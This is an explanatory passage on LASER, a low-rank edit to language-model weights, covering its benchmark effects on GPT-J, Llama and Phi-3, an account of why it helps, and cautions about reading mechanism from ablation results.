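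The table shows accuracy before and after LASER on some of the tasks. RoBERTa is a later version of BERT, and GPT-J is an open language model with 6 billion parameters.

| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts such as a person's native language) | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| HotPotQA (questions with longer answers) | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
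| Guessing gender from a biography | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |

The improvements came mostly from feed-forward matrices in later layers. The same treatment hurt performance in early layers. On CounterFact, GPT-J improved most on facts that were rare in its training data.

When GPT-J gave a wrong answer that LASER corrected, the original answer was often a common word such as "the" or "of". With only the small singular values, which LASER removes, the model produced either common words or incorrect answers of the right type, such as a different language. The LASER paper suggests that the directions with small singular values hold competing answers, which interfere with the correct one.

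The edit also slightly worsened GPT-J's general text prediction, raising its perplexity from 4.8 to as much as 5.0, so the deleted directions were not purely noise. This agrees with the later finding by Staats and colleagues that small singular values can carry learned information.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) argue in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* that feed-forward layers learn simple word associations, such as "the" after "in", while attention layers learn to use the wider context. In their explanation, LASER weakens the associations, so the model can give the answer that fits the context.

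Researchers tested this with a small two-layer transformer. After a trigger token, the correct next token was half the time one that the model had to find earlier in the text and half the time a fixed generic token. The trained model predicted both about equally often. When they removed its second feed-forward layer, the probability of the token from the text rose to about 98 per cent.

The feed-forward layer learned the generic token first. It receives the trigger directly as input, whereas an untrained attention layer averages over all the tokens in the text. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model after one training step, the attention layer needs a number of examples proportional to the vocabulary size to learn the association reliably, while the feed-forward layer needs far fewer.

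In a version without feed-forward layers, the value matrix stored the generic token in the direction with the smallest nonzero singular value. Researchers rarely know exactly what a small singular direction contains, but in this case they do. The model had learned this association correctly from the training data, and deleting it helped only because the generic token no longer counted as a right answer in the test.

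The same issue affects tests on real models. After "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. LASER changed these to 0.027 and 0.300. But the original model had also recalled the country, since it continued with "the north of Spain". It also answered "Spain" without LASER when "the country of" was added to the prompt. CounterFact checks the predicted next token, so some of GPT-J's improvement may come from answering more directly rather than from recovering lost facts.

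The benefit of LASER also depends on the prompt. On GSM8K, LASER raised the accuracy of Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 per cent when the prompt contained one worked example. With the standard eight examples, accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7 to 82.3 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B also gained a little with one example but dropped from 56.0 to 53.8 per cent with eight. LASER may have little left to correct when the prompt already makes clear what kind of answer is wanted.

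### From damage to mechanism

If deleting a singular direction makes a model worse, the model depended on that direction in some way, but the direction does not necessarily perform the task being tested. Later layers may have adapted to its presence, as they did to the frozen random layers in Staats and colleagues' image network.

The drop in score from deleting singular directions does not measure how much of the task they perform, because the layers depend on one another. In one set of GSM8K results, deleting the top query-key directions from single Llama layers lowered the score by 4.9 to 21.2 points. Over nine layers, these losses add up to 99.5 points, more than the original score of 57.8. Deleting the directions from all nine layers together lowered the score by 34.3 points.

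A direction may contribute to a task even if deleting it has little effect, because other parts of the model can compensate. That may be why deleting GPT-2's fire direction lowered the probability of one word but barely changed the model's overall behaviour.

A claim about mechanism needs a more specific prediction. For a query-key direction, the singular vectors should indicate which pairs of tokens it helps to match. Researchers could use these pairs to predict which prompts will fail without the direction, then delete it and check that those prompts fail while similar prompts without such pairs still work. They could also restore only that direction in a model whose top directions had all been deleted, and see whether the predicted prompts recover. If random directions with the same singular values worked just as well, the model would need large singular values there, but not the particular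 pattern the singular vectors seemed to show.
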